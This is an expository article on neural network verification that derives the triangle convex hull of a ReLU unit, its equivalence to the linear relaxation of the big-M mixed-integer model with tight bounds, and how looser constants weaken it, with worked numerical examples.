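# The convex hull of a ReLU unit and the tightest bounds on its pre-activation value

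## What is a ReLU unit, and why replace it with a convex set?

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a small component of a neural network that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Networks of ReLUs classify images and control machines, and a recurring concern is that a tiny change to the input can flip the output. Since about 2017, researchers have used mathematical optimisation to prove that no such change exists for a given network and input. Many of these proofs replace the ReLU, whose graph has a kink at zero, with a convex set, which is a shape without dents or holes. This set contains every pair of input and output values the unit can produce, along with some it can't. A smaller set lets more proofs succeed, and its size depends on the largest and smallest values that can enter the unit.

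### A network, layer by layer

A feedforward network arranges its units in layers, and every layer works on the outputs of the layer before. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the input might be the brightness of the 784 pixels in a small image. A unit in the first layer multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called its bias. The total is the unit's pre-activation value, g. The unit then applies the ReLU to get its output, h:

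g = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,  h = max(0, g)

Units in the second layer do the same with the first layer's outputs in place of the pixels, and so on. The last layer usually has no ReLU. It produces one score per digit, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score.

A unit is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. This switching makes the network nonlinear. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, that without a nonlinear step, any number of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum.

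Consider a unit with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and g = 3x₁ − 2x₂. The input (1, 0) gives g = 3, the input (0, 1) gives g = −2, and the other inputs give values in between. The unit is therefore unstable, meaning that some allowed inputs make it active and others don't. Adding a bias of 2 would move the range to [0, 5] and make the unit stably active, with h = g for every allowed input. A bias of −3 would instead move the range to [−5, 0] and make the unit stably inactive, with h = 0. Stability depends on both the weights and the allowed inputs, so shrinking the set of allowed inputs can leave fewer unstable units. Only unstable units cause difficulty, because h is a linear function of g when a unit is stable.

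### The robustness question

Huchette and colleagues reproduce a photograph of a husky that an image classifier labels correctly. After a small, targeted change to the pixels, the same classifier labels it a wallaby. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example.

Checking robustness means determining whether an adversarial example exists near an image that the network correctly puts in class i. If each pixel can change by at most a small amount ε, the allowed images form a box around the original. For each other class k, the task is to find the image in the box that maximises the score of k minus the score of i. If that maximum is negative for every k, no image in the box changes the classification. If it is positive for some k, the image that reaches it is an adversarial example.

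Many attack methods search the box for adversarial examples, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) recall that attackers had broken many of the defences submitted to one machine-learning conference before its reviewers had finished reading. An exact method can prove that an image has no adversarial examples in the box. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) tested a digit classifier with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none.

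### Why the kink is a problem

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A solid cube is convex, and a crescent isn't.

The graph of a ReLU, the set of pairs (g, h) that the unit can produce, isn't convex either. For the unit above, the graph is flat from (−2, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (3, 3). The midpoint between its two ends, (0.5, 1.5), is not on the graph, because the unit outputs 0.5 at g = 0.5.

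This matters because convexity makes optimisation dependable. When maximising a linear function over a convex set, any local maximum is also a global maximum, so an algorithm can stop once no nearby point is better. Over a non-convex set, the algorithm can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, ran into this problem when they looked for inputs that would activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. A preliminary gradient-based search often failed to find any input that activated the unit at all.

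The alternative is to treat every combination of active and inactive units separately, since the network is linear within each. With n units there may be as many as 2ⁿ combinations. Not all of them occur in practice, but the number that do can still be enormous. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with a single input between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs per layer. Its output is a zigzag with 4 pieces after one layer, 16 after two, and 4ᴸ after L, so ten layers, or forty units, give more than a million pieces. *(DNN)^2* (2026) notes that verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve a huge family of other problems that have no known fast method.

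### Convex hulls, linear programs and shadows

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For a flat shape, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the shape and released. The convex hull of an unstable ReLU's bent graph is a triangle.

Convex sets with flat sides are especially useful because linear programming can optimise over them. A linear program (LP) maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Each inequality removes everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the points that remain are called feasible. EPFL's *Convex sets* (2018) states that the feasible points form a polyhedron, which may extend forever in some direction, and that polyhedra are convex.

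A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program (LP) in which some variables must take whole-number values. If height in a room represents a variable z that must be 0 or 1, the only permitted points are on the floor and the ceiling. The linear relaxation drops the whole-number requirement and lets z take any value from 0 to 1, which allows points in between. The relaxation is faster to solve, because standard methods solve LPs efficiently, while MILPs are NP-hard (*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017).

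Comparing models that use different variables also requires projection. Suppose a model describes points with three coordinates, g, h and z, but only g and h are of interest. The model's projection onto the (g, h) plane is the set of pairs (g, h) for which at least one value of z makes the triple feasible. It is the shadow the feasible set would cast on that plane under a light shining along the z direction. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, list projection among the operations that keep a convex set convex, so the projection of a linear relaxation is also convex.

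### Why a relaxation may add points but never remove them

Suppose a verifier replaces every ReLU graph in a network with a convex set that contains it. The relaxed problem then includes every computation the real network can perform, along with some that no input produces. Its maximum is therefore at least as high as the true maximum. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states this as a lemma, and the proof takes one line.

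The relaxation is safe because it never underestimates the maximum. Suppose the true maximum of "wrong score minus right score" is −0.4, so the network is robust on this box. A good relaxation might put the maximum at −0.1, which is still negative and so still proves robustness. A poor one might put it at 2.3, which leaves the question open, because the point that reaches it may involve a unit with g = 0.5 and h = 1.5, which no real ReLU produces. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) explains that verifiers of this type then return "unknown". When Wong and Kolter use such a relaxation to screen inputs, it flags some harmless images as suspicious but misses no adversarial image within the allowed distance.

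A verification method is sound if it certifies only true claims, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. Relaxation alone is sound but incomplete. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes branch and bound, the standard way to restore completeness. The verifier picks an unstable unit and handles g ≥ 0 and g < 0 as separate cases. In each case the unit's graph is a straight line, so it has no relaxation error. If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits on another unit. Each further split can double the number of cases, so a looser starting relaxation usually means more work.

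### The mixed-integer model of one unit

An exact model of the unit is also within reach, using linear constraints and a single 0-1 variable. In the notation of Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, it reads:

g = h − h̄,  h ≤ Hz,  h̄ ≤ H̄(1 − z),  h ≥ 0,  h̄ ≥ 0,  z ∈ {0, 1}

Here h̄ = max(0, −g) is the complement of the output. One can think of it as the output of an imaginary second unit that is active exactly when the real unit's pre-activation value g is negative. The big-M constants H and H̄ are upper bounds on h and h̄.

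The equation g = h − h̄ splits g into a positive part h and a negative part h̄, but it doesn't determine their values uniquely. If g = 1, then h = 1 and h̄ = 0 satisfy it, but so do h = 2 and h̄ = 1. Fischetti and Jo identify this as the one real difficulty in modelling a ReLU. The model also has to force at least one of the two parts to be zero. Requiring the product of h and h̄ to be zero would do this, but that constraint isn't linear. The variable z enforces the same condition with linear constraints.

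When z = 1, the third constraint becomes h̄ ≤ 0, and since h̄ can't be negative, h̄ = 0. Then g = h, so g is between 0 and H, inclusive, and the unit is active, with its output equal to the pre-activation value.

The unit is inactive when z = 0. The second constraint then becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and g = −h̄, which lies between −H̄ and 0.

Together the two cases cover every g from −H̄ to H, and h = max(0, g) in both. At g = 0, z can take either value. This ambiguity doesn't affect the output, but Serra and Ramalingam have to deal with it because they count patterns of active units.

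The constants must be valid, meaning that g never exceeds H and −g never exceeds H̄ for any allowed input. For the unit g = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the pair H = 3, H̄ = 2 is valid, and so is H = 100, H̄ = 100. Both pairs describe the unit exactly. H = 2 is invalid because the input (1, 0) has g = 3, so the model would have no solution for that input. The model could then exclude an adversarial example in that corner of the box, which would make the resulting proof false. A constant that is too large doesn't exclude any allowed inputs, so it can't cause this error.

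Many papers eliminate h̄ by substituting h̄ = h − g, which turns the constraints on h̄ into h ≥ g and h ≤ g + H̄(1 − z). Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves by the same two cases that this version is exact for any valid bounds. A model of a whole network contains one copy of the unit model for each unstable unit, with the outputs of each layer feeding the sums of the next. Fischetti and Jo observe that running the network on any allowed input immediately gives a feasible solution, a convenience many MILPs lack, so the solver's effort goes into finding the best one.

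### Where these models came from

The model draws on several earlier papers, most of them from 2017. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a version with one constant M per unit to compute how much total disturbance a classifier tolerates before it loses confidence in its answer. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used a constant described only as "sufficiently large" to determine whether a network can ever produce a given output. They tested a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, checking, for example, whether it would always favor pushing right by a clear margin when the pole was leaning right.

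Fischetti and Jo bounded the positive and negative parts separately and used the model to build adversarial digits, such as a 0 that the network classifies as a 5, often by changing two or three well-chosen pixels. They acknowledged that they couldn't claim the model was new, because another group had independently used a similar one to count the linear pieces of a network. Tjeng and colleagues later applied the approach to networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely by showing that most units were stable over the small boxes in question and so needed no 0-1 variable.

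The uses have since spread beyond verification. Huchette and colleagues describe engineers who train a network to imitate a chemical process and then embed it in a larger planning problem. They also describe others who use the model to find and remove stable units, which gives a smaller network that computes the same function. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls the big-M formulation the most widely used for ReLUs.

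### Correct models and strong relaxations

Any valid constants give a correct model, but the choice of constants matters a great deal when z can be a fraction. This is the case in the linear relaxation of the 0-1 problem. MILP solvers repeatedly solve this relaxation instead of working on the 0-1 problem directly, and they use the result to decide which cases they can discard. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) notes that the relaxation is easier and faster to solve.

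At the input (0.5, 0.5), g = 0.5 and the true output is 0.5. With H = 3 and H̄ = 2, the relaxation allows h to rise as high as 1.5, at z = 0.5. Raising both constants to 100 weakens the relaxation, allowing h to reach 50.25. Cheng and colleagues warned of this weakness in 2017. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, note that valid but loose bounds leave the formulation correct but can make it much slower to solve.

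## Why is the triangle the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU?

Suppose the pre-activation value g of an unstable unit can take any value from −H̄ to H, with H and H̄ both positive, and we know nothing else about g. The smallest convex set containing every pair (g, h), where h is the unit's output, is then a triangle described by three inequalities. Verifiers have used this triangle since 2017, although many of the fastest replace it with a larger shape that is easier to compute with.

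### Three corners and three inequalities

The graph of the unit has two straight pieces, a flat one from (−H̄, 0) to (0, 0) and a sloping one from (0, 0) to (H, H). Any convex set that contains the graph must contain the line segment joining the graph's two ends. That segment and the two pieces of the graph enclose a triangle with corners (−H̄, 0), (0, 0) and (H, H).

Each side of the triangle gives one inequality. The triangle lies above its flat side, so h ≥ 0, and above its sloping lower side, so h ≥ g. Its top side rises by H over a horizontal distance of H + H̄, which makes the slope H/(H + H̄), and the triangle lies below it. The full description is:

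h ≥ 0,  h ≥ g,  h ≤ H(g + H̄)/(H + H̄)

The bounds on h already imply −H̄ ≤ g ≤ H, so the limits on g don't have to be stated separately. If g were below −H̄, the upper bound on h would be negative, contradicting h ≥ 0. If g were above H, the upper bound would be less than g, contradicting h ≥ g.

For the unit g = 3x₁ − 2x₂ with inputs between 0 and 1, H = 3 and H̄ = 2, so the upper limit is h ≤ 0.6g + 1.2. At g = 0.5, h can be at most 1.5, the same value as in the linear relaxation of the mixed-integer model with these constants.

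### Why nothing smaller works

To prove that this triangle is the convex hull, we need to show that it contains the graph and that every convex set containing the graph also contains the triangle.

The graph of h = max(0, g) lies inside the triangle. The output h is never below 0 or below g, so only the upper limit needs checking. When g is between −H̄ and 0, h is 0 and the upper limit is at least 0. When g is between 0 and H, h equals g, and the upper limit is at least g because g is at most H.

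For the other half, note that all three corners are points of the graph. A convex set that contains three points also contains every weighted average of them, as long as the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Any point (g, h) can be written as such a sum with these weights:

- h/H on the corner (H, H)
- (h − g)/H̄ on the corner (−H̄, 0)
- whatever remains, 1 − h/H − (h − g)/H̄, on the corner (0, 0)

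The weight on (H, H) is non-negative exactly when h ≥ 0, and the weight on (−H̄, 0) is non-negative exactly when h ≥ g. Multiplying out shows that the remaining weight is non-negative exactly when h is at or below the upper limit. So every point that satisfies the three inequalities is a weighted average of the corners, and every convex set containing the graph must contain it.

In the running example, the point (0.5, 1) is a weighted average of three points on the graph, with weight 1/3 on (3, 3), 1/4 on (−2, 0) and 5/12 on (0, 0). Any convex set that contains the whole graph must therefore contain (0.5, 1).

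None of the three inequalities is redundant. Gokavarapu proves this for the upper limit by noting that (−H̄, 0) and (H, H) both satisfy it with equality, so it is an edge of the triangle. Without it, h could be arbitrarily large.

The triangle has a base of length H̄ and a height of H, so its area is H·H̄/2. This is 3 in the running example, but it would be 5,000 with the equally valid constants H = H̄ = 100. As either constant approaches zero, the triangle flattens onto the graph. The vertical gap between the top side and the graph is largest at g = 0, where it equals H·H̄/(H + H̄), or 1.2 in the example.

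### The triangle in verification

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses the three inequalities in an exact solver called Planet. The solver searches through combinations of active and inactive units. Before each new choice, it solves a linear program that constrains every undecided unit to its triangle and every decided unit to its straight line. If the program has no solution, no combination that extends the current choices can work, so the solver can discard them all.

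Wong and Kolter used the same triangle a year later and credited Ehlers, but left out the search. They took the bound from the triangles alone and trained networks to make that bound as good as possible. Their upper limit looks different because they multiplied out the fraction.

The triangle has several names. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) calls it the Planet relaxation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) calls it the Δ-relaxation. Serra and Ramalingam call it the convex outer approximation.

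### Looser shapes that are faster to use

With a triangle for every unstable unit, verification becomes a linear program. Wong and Kolter considered even this impractical for deep networks, since the program has a variable for every unit and a verifier must solve a new one for each image and each wrong class. Faster methods use a larger convex set so that they can compute a bound without a solver. The table compares the common choices of convex set when g is between −2 and 3.

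| Shape | Lower limit on h | Upper limit on h | Area in general | Area on [−2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 and g | 0.6g + 1.2 | H·H̄/2 | 3 |
| One lower line, α = 1 | g | 0.6g + 1.2 | H̄(H + H̄)/2 | 5 |
| Parallelogram, α = 0.6 | 0.6g | 0.6g + 1.2 | H·H̄ | 6 |
| One lower line, α = 0 | 0 | 0.6g + 1.2 | H(H + H̄)/2 | 7.5 |
| Box | 0 | 3 | H(H + H̄) | 15 |

The box only limits h to between 0 and 3, whatever the value of g. Interval arithmetic uses this shape, computing the range of each layer's values from the ranges in the previous layer.

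The other shapes keep the triangle's top side but replace its lower boundary, which bends at zero, with a single line. The bound h ≥ αg is valid for any α between 0 and 1, because the line h = αg passes through the bend and stays on or below the graph on both sides. Any other slope would cut off part of the graph. If α equals the slope of the top side, the shape is a parallelogram with twice the area of the triangle. The parallelogram allows negative outputs, down to −1.2 at g = −2, which even the box rules out.

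*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) sorts the main methods by their choice of α. Fast-Lin and DeepZ use the parallelogram. CROWN and DeepPoly set α to 0 or 1 separately for each unit, whichever gives the smaller area, so α = 1 when H is larger than H̄ and α = 0 when H̄ is larger. The resulting shape is never larger than the parallelogram. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, treats Fast-Lin as a special case and reports that the adaptive choice certifies robustness to larger changes in the input.

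A small calculation shows where the speed comes from. Suppose a network's output is y = h − x₁, where h is the output of the running unit, and the task is to find a lower bound on y. Since h enters with a plus sign, replacing it with its lower line can only reduce y:

y ≥ α(3x₁ − 2x₂) − x₁ = (3α − 1)x₁ − 2αx₂

The right-hand side is linear in the inputs, so setting each input with a positive coefficient to 0 and each input with a negative coefficient to 1 minimizes it over the box without a solver. The resulting bound is −1 for α = 0, −1.2 for the parallelogram and −2 for α = 1. The triangle requires a linear program and gives −2/3, which is the true minimum and is reached by the network at the input (2/3, 1).

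For an upper bound on y, the same substitution with the top line gives 2, which is the true maximum. The box gives a looser bound of 3 because it allows h to be 3 even when x₁ is not 1.

The example also shows that a smaller area doesn't always give a tighter bound. The shape with α = 1 has the smallest area of the single-line shapes in the table, but it gives the worst lower bound on y. The best slope here is α = 1/3, which gives −2/3, the same bound as the triangle. Wong and Kolter prove a general version of this result. The dual of the triangle's linear program, a companion problem with the same optimal value, has one free slope α between 0 and 1 for each unstable unit. The best slopes give the same bound as the triangles, and any other slopes in that range still give a valid bound. In practice, Wong and Kolter used the parallelogram's slopes instead of searching for the best ones, so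 they could compute a bound with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network.

In a deeper network, the substitution continues backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. The lines for each layer depend on the range of g in that layer, so the method must find those ranges first, starting from the input. Roth notes that the total work grows with the square of the number of layers, while the work for interval arithmetic grows linearly. The extra work lets the method account for cancellations between terms that share an input, such as h and x₁ above, which interval arithmetic misses.

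Verifiers can also use different relaxations for different bounds. Lu and Kumar explain that branch and bound requires a very large number of ranges for the network's hidden units, so it mostly uses rough estimates for them. A tighter relaxation is more useful for the final bound, which determines whether the verifier has to split a case again.

### The same construction for other activation functions

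The ReLU is an activation function, a nonlinear function that a unit applies to g. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the convex hull of an activation function's graph over an interval is the region between the greatest convex function that stays on or below the activation function and the least concave function that stays on or above it. A convex function never rises above the line segment between any two points of its graph, and a concave function never falls below it.

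The proof starts from the fact that a closed convex set, one that includes its boundary, is the intersection of all the half-planes that contain it. The half-planes containing the graph are of three kinds. Those that limit the output from below together give the greatest convex function below the graph, and those that limit it from above together give the least concave function above the graph. Those with a vertical boundary only restrict g to the interval.

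The rule gives the triangle when applied to the ReLU. The ReLU is convex, so the greatest convex function below it is max(0, g), which gives h ≥ 0 and h ≥ g. A concave function above the graph must be at least 0 at −H̄ and at least H at H, so it can't fall below the line joining (−H̄, 0) and (H, H). That line is also concave and lies above the graph, so it is the least concave function above the graph.

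Other activation functions have hulls of other shapes. A step function outputs 0 when g is negative and 1 otherwise. Over [−2, 3] its hull has four sides, with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 1). For the S-shaped function tanh, the hull's boundary consists of two straight segments and parts of the curve. For a layer of ReLUs, if all we know is a separate range for each unit's g, the hull is the Cartesian product of the units' triangles.

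Ehlers proposed linear constraints for MaxPool, a unit that outputs the largest of its inputs, and described them as the tightest possible. Salman and colleagues point out that they are looser than the convex hull, so by this rule they are not optimal. The constraints use only the lower limit of each input. For two inputs between 0 and 1, they allow an output of 2 when both inputs are 1, although the true output is 1. Ehlers's constraints for the ReLU match the hull exactly.

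### Why the Lagrangian dual gives the same bound

Another way to bound a network's output is to leave the ReLUs as they are and relax the equations that connect them. Suppose we want a lower bound on the margin, which is the right class's score minus the wrong class's score. The exact problem minimises the margin subject to equations such as h = max(0, g) for every unit. The Lagrangian method replaces each equation with a penalty added to the margin. The penalty is the difference between the equation's two sides, multiplied by a number called a multiplier, which may be positive or negative.

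Every real computation of the network satisfies all the equations, so its penalties are zero. The minimum of the new expression therefore can't exceed the true minimum, whatever the multipliers are. The Lagrangian dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make this lower bound as high as possible.

This method solves the dual of the original problem, which uses the exact ReLU and no triangles. Salman and colleagues prove that it still gives exactly the same bound as the relaxation built from convex hulls, if both methods use the same range for each pre-activation value.

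Fixing the Lagrange multipliers splits the problem into a separate one for each unit, which is to minimize a linear function of g and h over the unit's graph. Suppose the function is 0.5g − h, with g between −2 and 3. It equals −1 at (−2, 0), 0 at (0, 0) and −1.5 at (3, 3), so its minimum over the graph is −1.5. Replacing the graph with the triangle adds only weighted averages of points on the graph. At each added point, the function is the same weighted average of its values at the corners, so it can't fall below −1.5. The minimum over the triangle is therefore the same as the minimum over the graph. This holds for every unit and every choice of multipliers, so the best multipliers give the same bound in both cases.

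Salman and colleagues credit Dvijotham and colleagues, who proposed this dual in 2018, with proving the ReLU case. Their own proof covers a wider range of activations, including tanh and the step function. To complete the argument, they had to show that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value. The standard condition for this, Slater's condition, can fail in a ReLU network. It requires a point that satisfies the inequalities strictly, and no such point exists if, for instance, a unit's only possible value of g is at the end of its stated range, where the triangle has no height.

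The dual is still useful. As Roth explains, every choice of dual variables gives a valid bound, so a solver can stop at any time and keep the one it has. But the result shows that the dual cannot give a tighter bound than the triangle, and the experiments of Salman and colleagues suggest that this limit matters in practice. A better bound requires narrower ranges for g, case splitting, or a relaxation that handles several pairs (g, h) jointly.

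### What "tightest" assumes

The triangle is the tightest convex set when the range of g is all we know about the unit. With more information, a smaller set may be possible. For example, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues obtain a tighter relaxation by working with the unit's inputs instead of g.

The stated range also has to be the true one. If a verifier uses H = H̄ = 100 for the running unit, the corners (−100, 0) and (100, 100) don't correspond to any input. The triangle is still a safe relaxation, but it is much larger than the convex hull of the pairs the unit can produce.

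A further assumption is that g takes every value between −H̄ and H, including 0. Salman and colleagues build this into their rule by taking the graph over the whole interval. The assumption always holds for a ReLU network whose allowed inputs form a box. Weighted sums and ReLUs are continuous, so g is a continuous function of the network's input, even for a unit many layers deep. The straight line between any two inputs in the box stays inside the box, and along it g takes every value between its values at the two ends. In the running example, g goes from −2 to 3 along the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and equals 0 at (0.4, 0.6). The same argument works for any connected set of inputs, meaning one that isn't split into separate pieces.

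The triangle can be looser than the convex hull when the inputs are discrete. Take a unit with g = 3x − 2, where x is 0 or 1 (for example, for a closed or open valve). Then g can only be −2 or 1, so the graph consists of the points (−2, 0) and (1, 1), and its convex hull is the line segment between them, h = (g + 2)/3. This segment is only the top side of the triangle over [−2, 1], which has area 1. The triangle includes points below the segment only because (0, 0) is one of its corners, and this unit never produces that point. If x could take any value from 0 to 1, g would be 0 at x = 2/3, and the triangle would again be the hull.

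In less extreme cases, the hull lies between the segment and the triangle. Suppose the allowed inputs form two separate boxes, and g ranges over [−2, −1] on one and [0.5, 3] on the other. The hull is then the triangle over [−2, 3] with its corner at the origin cut off by the line from (−1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which reduces the area from 3 to 2.75. A gap that doesn't include zero leaves the hull as the full triangle. For example, if g ranged over [−2, −1] and [−0.5, 3], all three corners would still be on the graph.

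## When do the big-M constants give exactly the triangle?

For the unit g = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the mixed-integer model's constants, H = 3 and H̄ = 2, are the largest values that g and −g reach. The model's linear relaxation and the triangle therefore have the same upper bound on h at every value of g, not only at 0.5. Serra and Ramalingam prove that constants chosen this way give exactly the triangle, provided neither is negative. Larger constants are still valid, but they always give a bigger set.

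### The lemma and its purpose

Lemma 1 of Serra and Ramalingam concerns a single unit. Let H be the maximum of g over the allowed inputs and H̄ the maximum of −g, and suppose both are at least zero. Dropping the whole-number requirement on z leaves these constraints:

g = h − h̄,  h ≤ Hz,  h̄ ≤ H̄(1 − z),  h ≥ 0,  h̄ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ z ≤ 1

According to the lemma, their projection onto the (g, h) plane is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over [−H̄, H]. The lemma assumes the two maxima are known, but finding them is a separate optimisation problem.

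Serra and Ramalingam needed this result to count the regions on which a network is linear. The number of regions is one measure of how complicated a function the network computes. Each region has its own pattern of 0s and 1s in the z variables, so counting regions means counting the patterns that the mixed-integer model allows. When g = 0, z can be either 0 or 1, which would produce spurious patterns. To exclude them, Serra and Ramalingam add a variable f, require f ≤ h + (1 − z)H for every unit, and count only the patterns for which f can be positive. When z = 1, this constraint becomes f ≤ h, so f can be positive only if the unit's output h is positive.

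Listing every pattern takes too long except in small networks, so Serra and Ramalingam estimate the number instead. Their method adds random constraints on whether the sum of a few chosen z variables is odd or even. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining patterns, so if some pattern usually satisfies all r constraints, the network probably has at least about 2ʳ regions. The solver has to search for such patterns many times, so a strong relaxation is valuable. In their experiments, they computed the smallest constants for every unit before sampling.

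Others had stated the result before them. They note that Huchette's doctoral thesis, *Advanced mixed-integer programming formulations* (2018), made a similar claim without proof. Tjeng and colleagues also remark that relaxing the 0-1 variable gives Ehlers's triangle. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) calls the equivalence a "folk-lore result" and proves it directly.

### Eliminating z and h̄

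A pair (g, h) belongs to the projection if some values of z and h̄ complete it to a feasible point. The proof removes these two variables one at a time, leaving conditions on g and h alone. We assume for now that H and H̄ are positive, so that we can divide by them.

Isolating z in each constraint that contains it gives two lower bounds and two upper bounds:

- z ≥ h/H and z ≥ 0
- z ≤ 1 − h̄/H̄ and z ≤ 1

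A suitable z exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. If one lower bound were above an upper bound, no number could satisfy both. If none is, the larger of the two lower bounds is itself a suitable z. Pairing the bounds gives four conditions, and z has disappeared from all of them:

- h/H ≤ 1 − h̄/H̄
- h/H ≤ 1, which is the same as h ≤ H
- 0 ≤ 1 − h̄/H̄, which is the same as h̄ ≤ H̄
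- 0 ≤ 1, which is always true

This procedure is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, and it works for any system of linear inequalities.

Removing h̄ is easier, because the equation g = h − h̄ leaves only one possible value for it, h − g. Substituting this value turns h̄ ≥ 0 into h ≥ g, and the full list becomes:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ g,  h/H + (h − g)/H̄ ≤ 1,  h ≤ H,  h − g ≤ H̄

The first two inequalities are the lower sides of the triangle. The third is its top side, because it requires the corner weight 1 − h/H − (h − g)/H̄ from the earlier proof to be non-negative.

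The last two inequalities, h ≤ H and h − g ≤ H̄, are redundant. Since h ≥ 0 and h ≥ g, the fractions h/H and (h − g)/H̄ are both non-negative. Their sum is at most 1, so neither can exceed 1, which gives the two inequalities. The remaining inequalities define exactly the triangle.

Each step replaced a set of conditions with an equivalent one, so the argument proves both directions at once. Gokavarapu proves them separately, first deriving the top side from the constraints on z, then constructing z = h/H for any given point in the triangle.

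For the unit g = 3x₁ − 2x₂, no input produces the point (h̄, h) = (0.5, 1), but the big-M constraints allow it for any z from 1/3 to 3/4. This interval shrinks as h rises towards the top side of the triangle, and at (0.5, 1.5) only z = 0.5 is possible. Above the top side, the lower bound on z exceeds the upper bound, so no value of z works.

The third inequality requires that the output, as a share of its maximum, and the complement, as a share of its own maximum, add up to at most 1. In the real unit one of the two shares is always zero, but the relaxation lets both be positive, so the unit can be, for example, half active and half inactive.

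### Why larger constants always loosen the relaxation

Serra and Ramalingam also state that the smallest constants are necessary for a stronger formulation. Their lemma proves only that these constants are sufficient, but a short calculation shows that they are also necessary.

Suppose a model uses valid constants H′ ≥ H and H̄′ ≥ H̄, where H and H̄ are still the true maxima and both are positive. The elimination never used the fact that the constants were maxima, so the same steps show that the relaxation projects onto the triangle over [−H̄′, H′]. Its top side is:

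h ≤ H′(g + H̄′)/(H′ + H̄′)

Some of this larger triangle lies outside the true range of g. A model excludes that part if it also contains the equation g = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and keeps the inputs within their allowed set. So the fair comparison is between −H̄ and H.

At the right end, where g = H, the true triangle allows only h = H. Subtracting H from the new limit gives the overshoot:

H′(H + H̄′)/(H′ + H̄′) − H = H̄′(H′ − H)/(H′ + H̄′)

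At the left end, g = −H̄ and the true triangle allows only h = 0, so the overshoot is the new limit itself:

H′(H̄′ − H̄)/(H′ + H̄′)

The first expression is zero only if H′ = H, and the second only if H̄′ = H̄, so both constants must be tight. If either constant is too large, the relaxation is looser at every value of g strictly inside the range, because the overshoot changes linearly between the two ends.

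If only one constant is loose, the relaxation loosens by a limited amount. If H′ = H and H̄′ grows, the top side pivots around its right end and flattens towards h = H, the top of the box that interval arithmetic uses. If H̄′ = H̄ and H′ grows, the top side pivots around its left end and steepens towards h = g + H̄. These two lines are the boundaries of the inequalities discarded as redundant in the proof. If both constants equal M, the upper bound on h is (g + M)/2, which grows without limit as M increases.

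*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports that smaller intervals for g typically produce a stronger relaxation and leave the solver fewer cases to explore. For a single unit, shrinking the interval always strengthens the relaxation, because it removes points from the graph and the hull of a subset lies inside the hull of the full set. The solver's total running time may not fall, though, because it also depends on the solver's choice of cases.

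### Tight constants against 10 and 10

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) uses the unit g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 with both inputs between 0 and 1. The largest value of g is 0.5, at (1, 1), and the smallest is −1.5, at (0, 0). The tight constants are therefore H = 0.5 and H̄ = 1.5, and the cap on h is 0.25g + 0.375.

Setting both constants to 10 avoids computing these maxima and is still valid, giving a cap of (g + 10)/2. The table compares these two choices with three others.

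| Constants (H′, H̄′) | Cap at g = −1.5 | Cap at g = −0.5 | Cap at g = 0 | Cap at g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 (tight) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 10 and 1.5 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 1.74 |
| 10 and 10 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 5 | 5.25 |

The input (1, 0) gives g = −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. The tight relaxation allows outputs up to 0.25, and the loose one allows outputs up to 4.75. A relaxation that keeps track of x₁ and x₂ separately can lower the 0.25 limit further. Over the true range of g, the tight triangle has an area of 0.375, and the region that the loose constants allow has an area of 9.375, 25 times as large.

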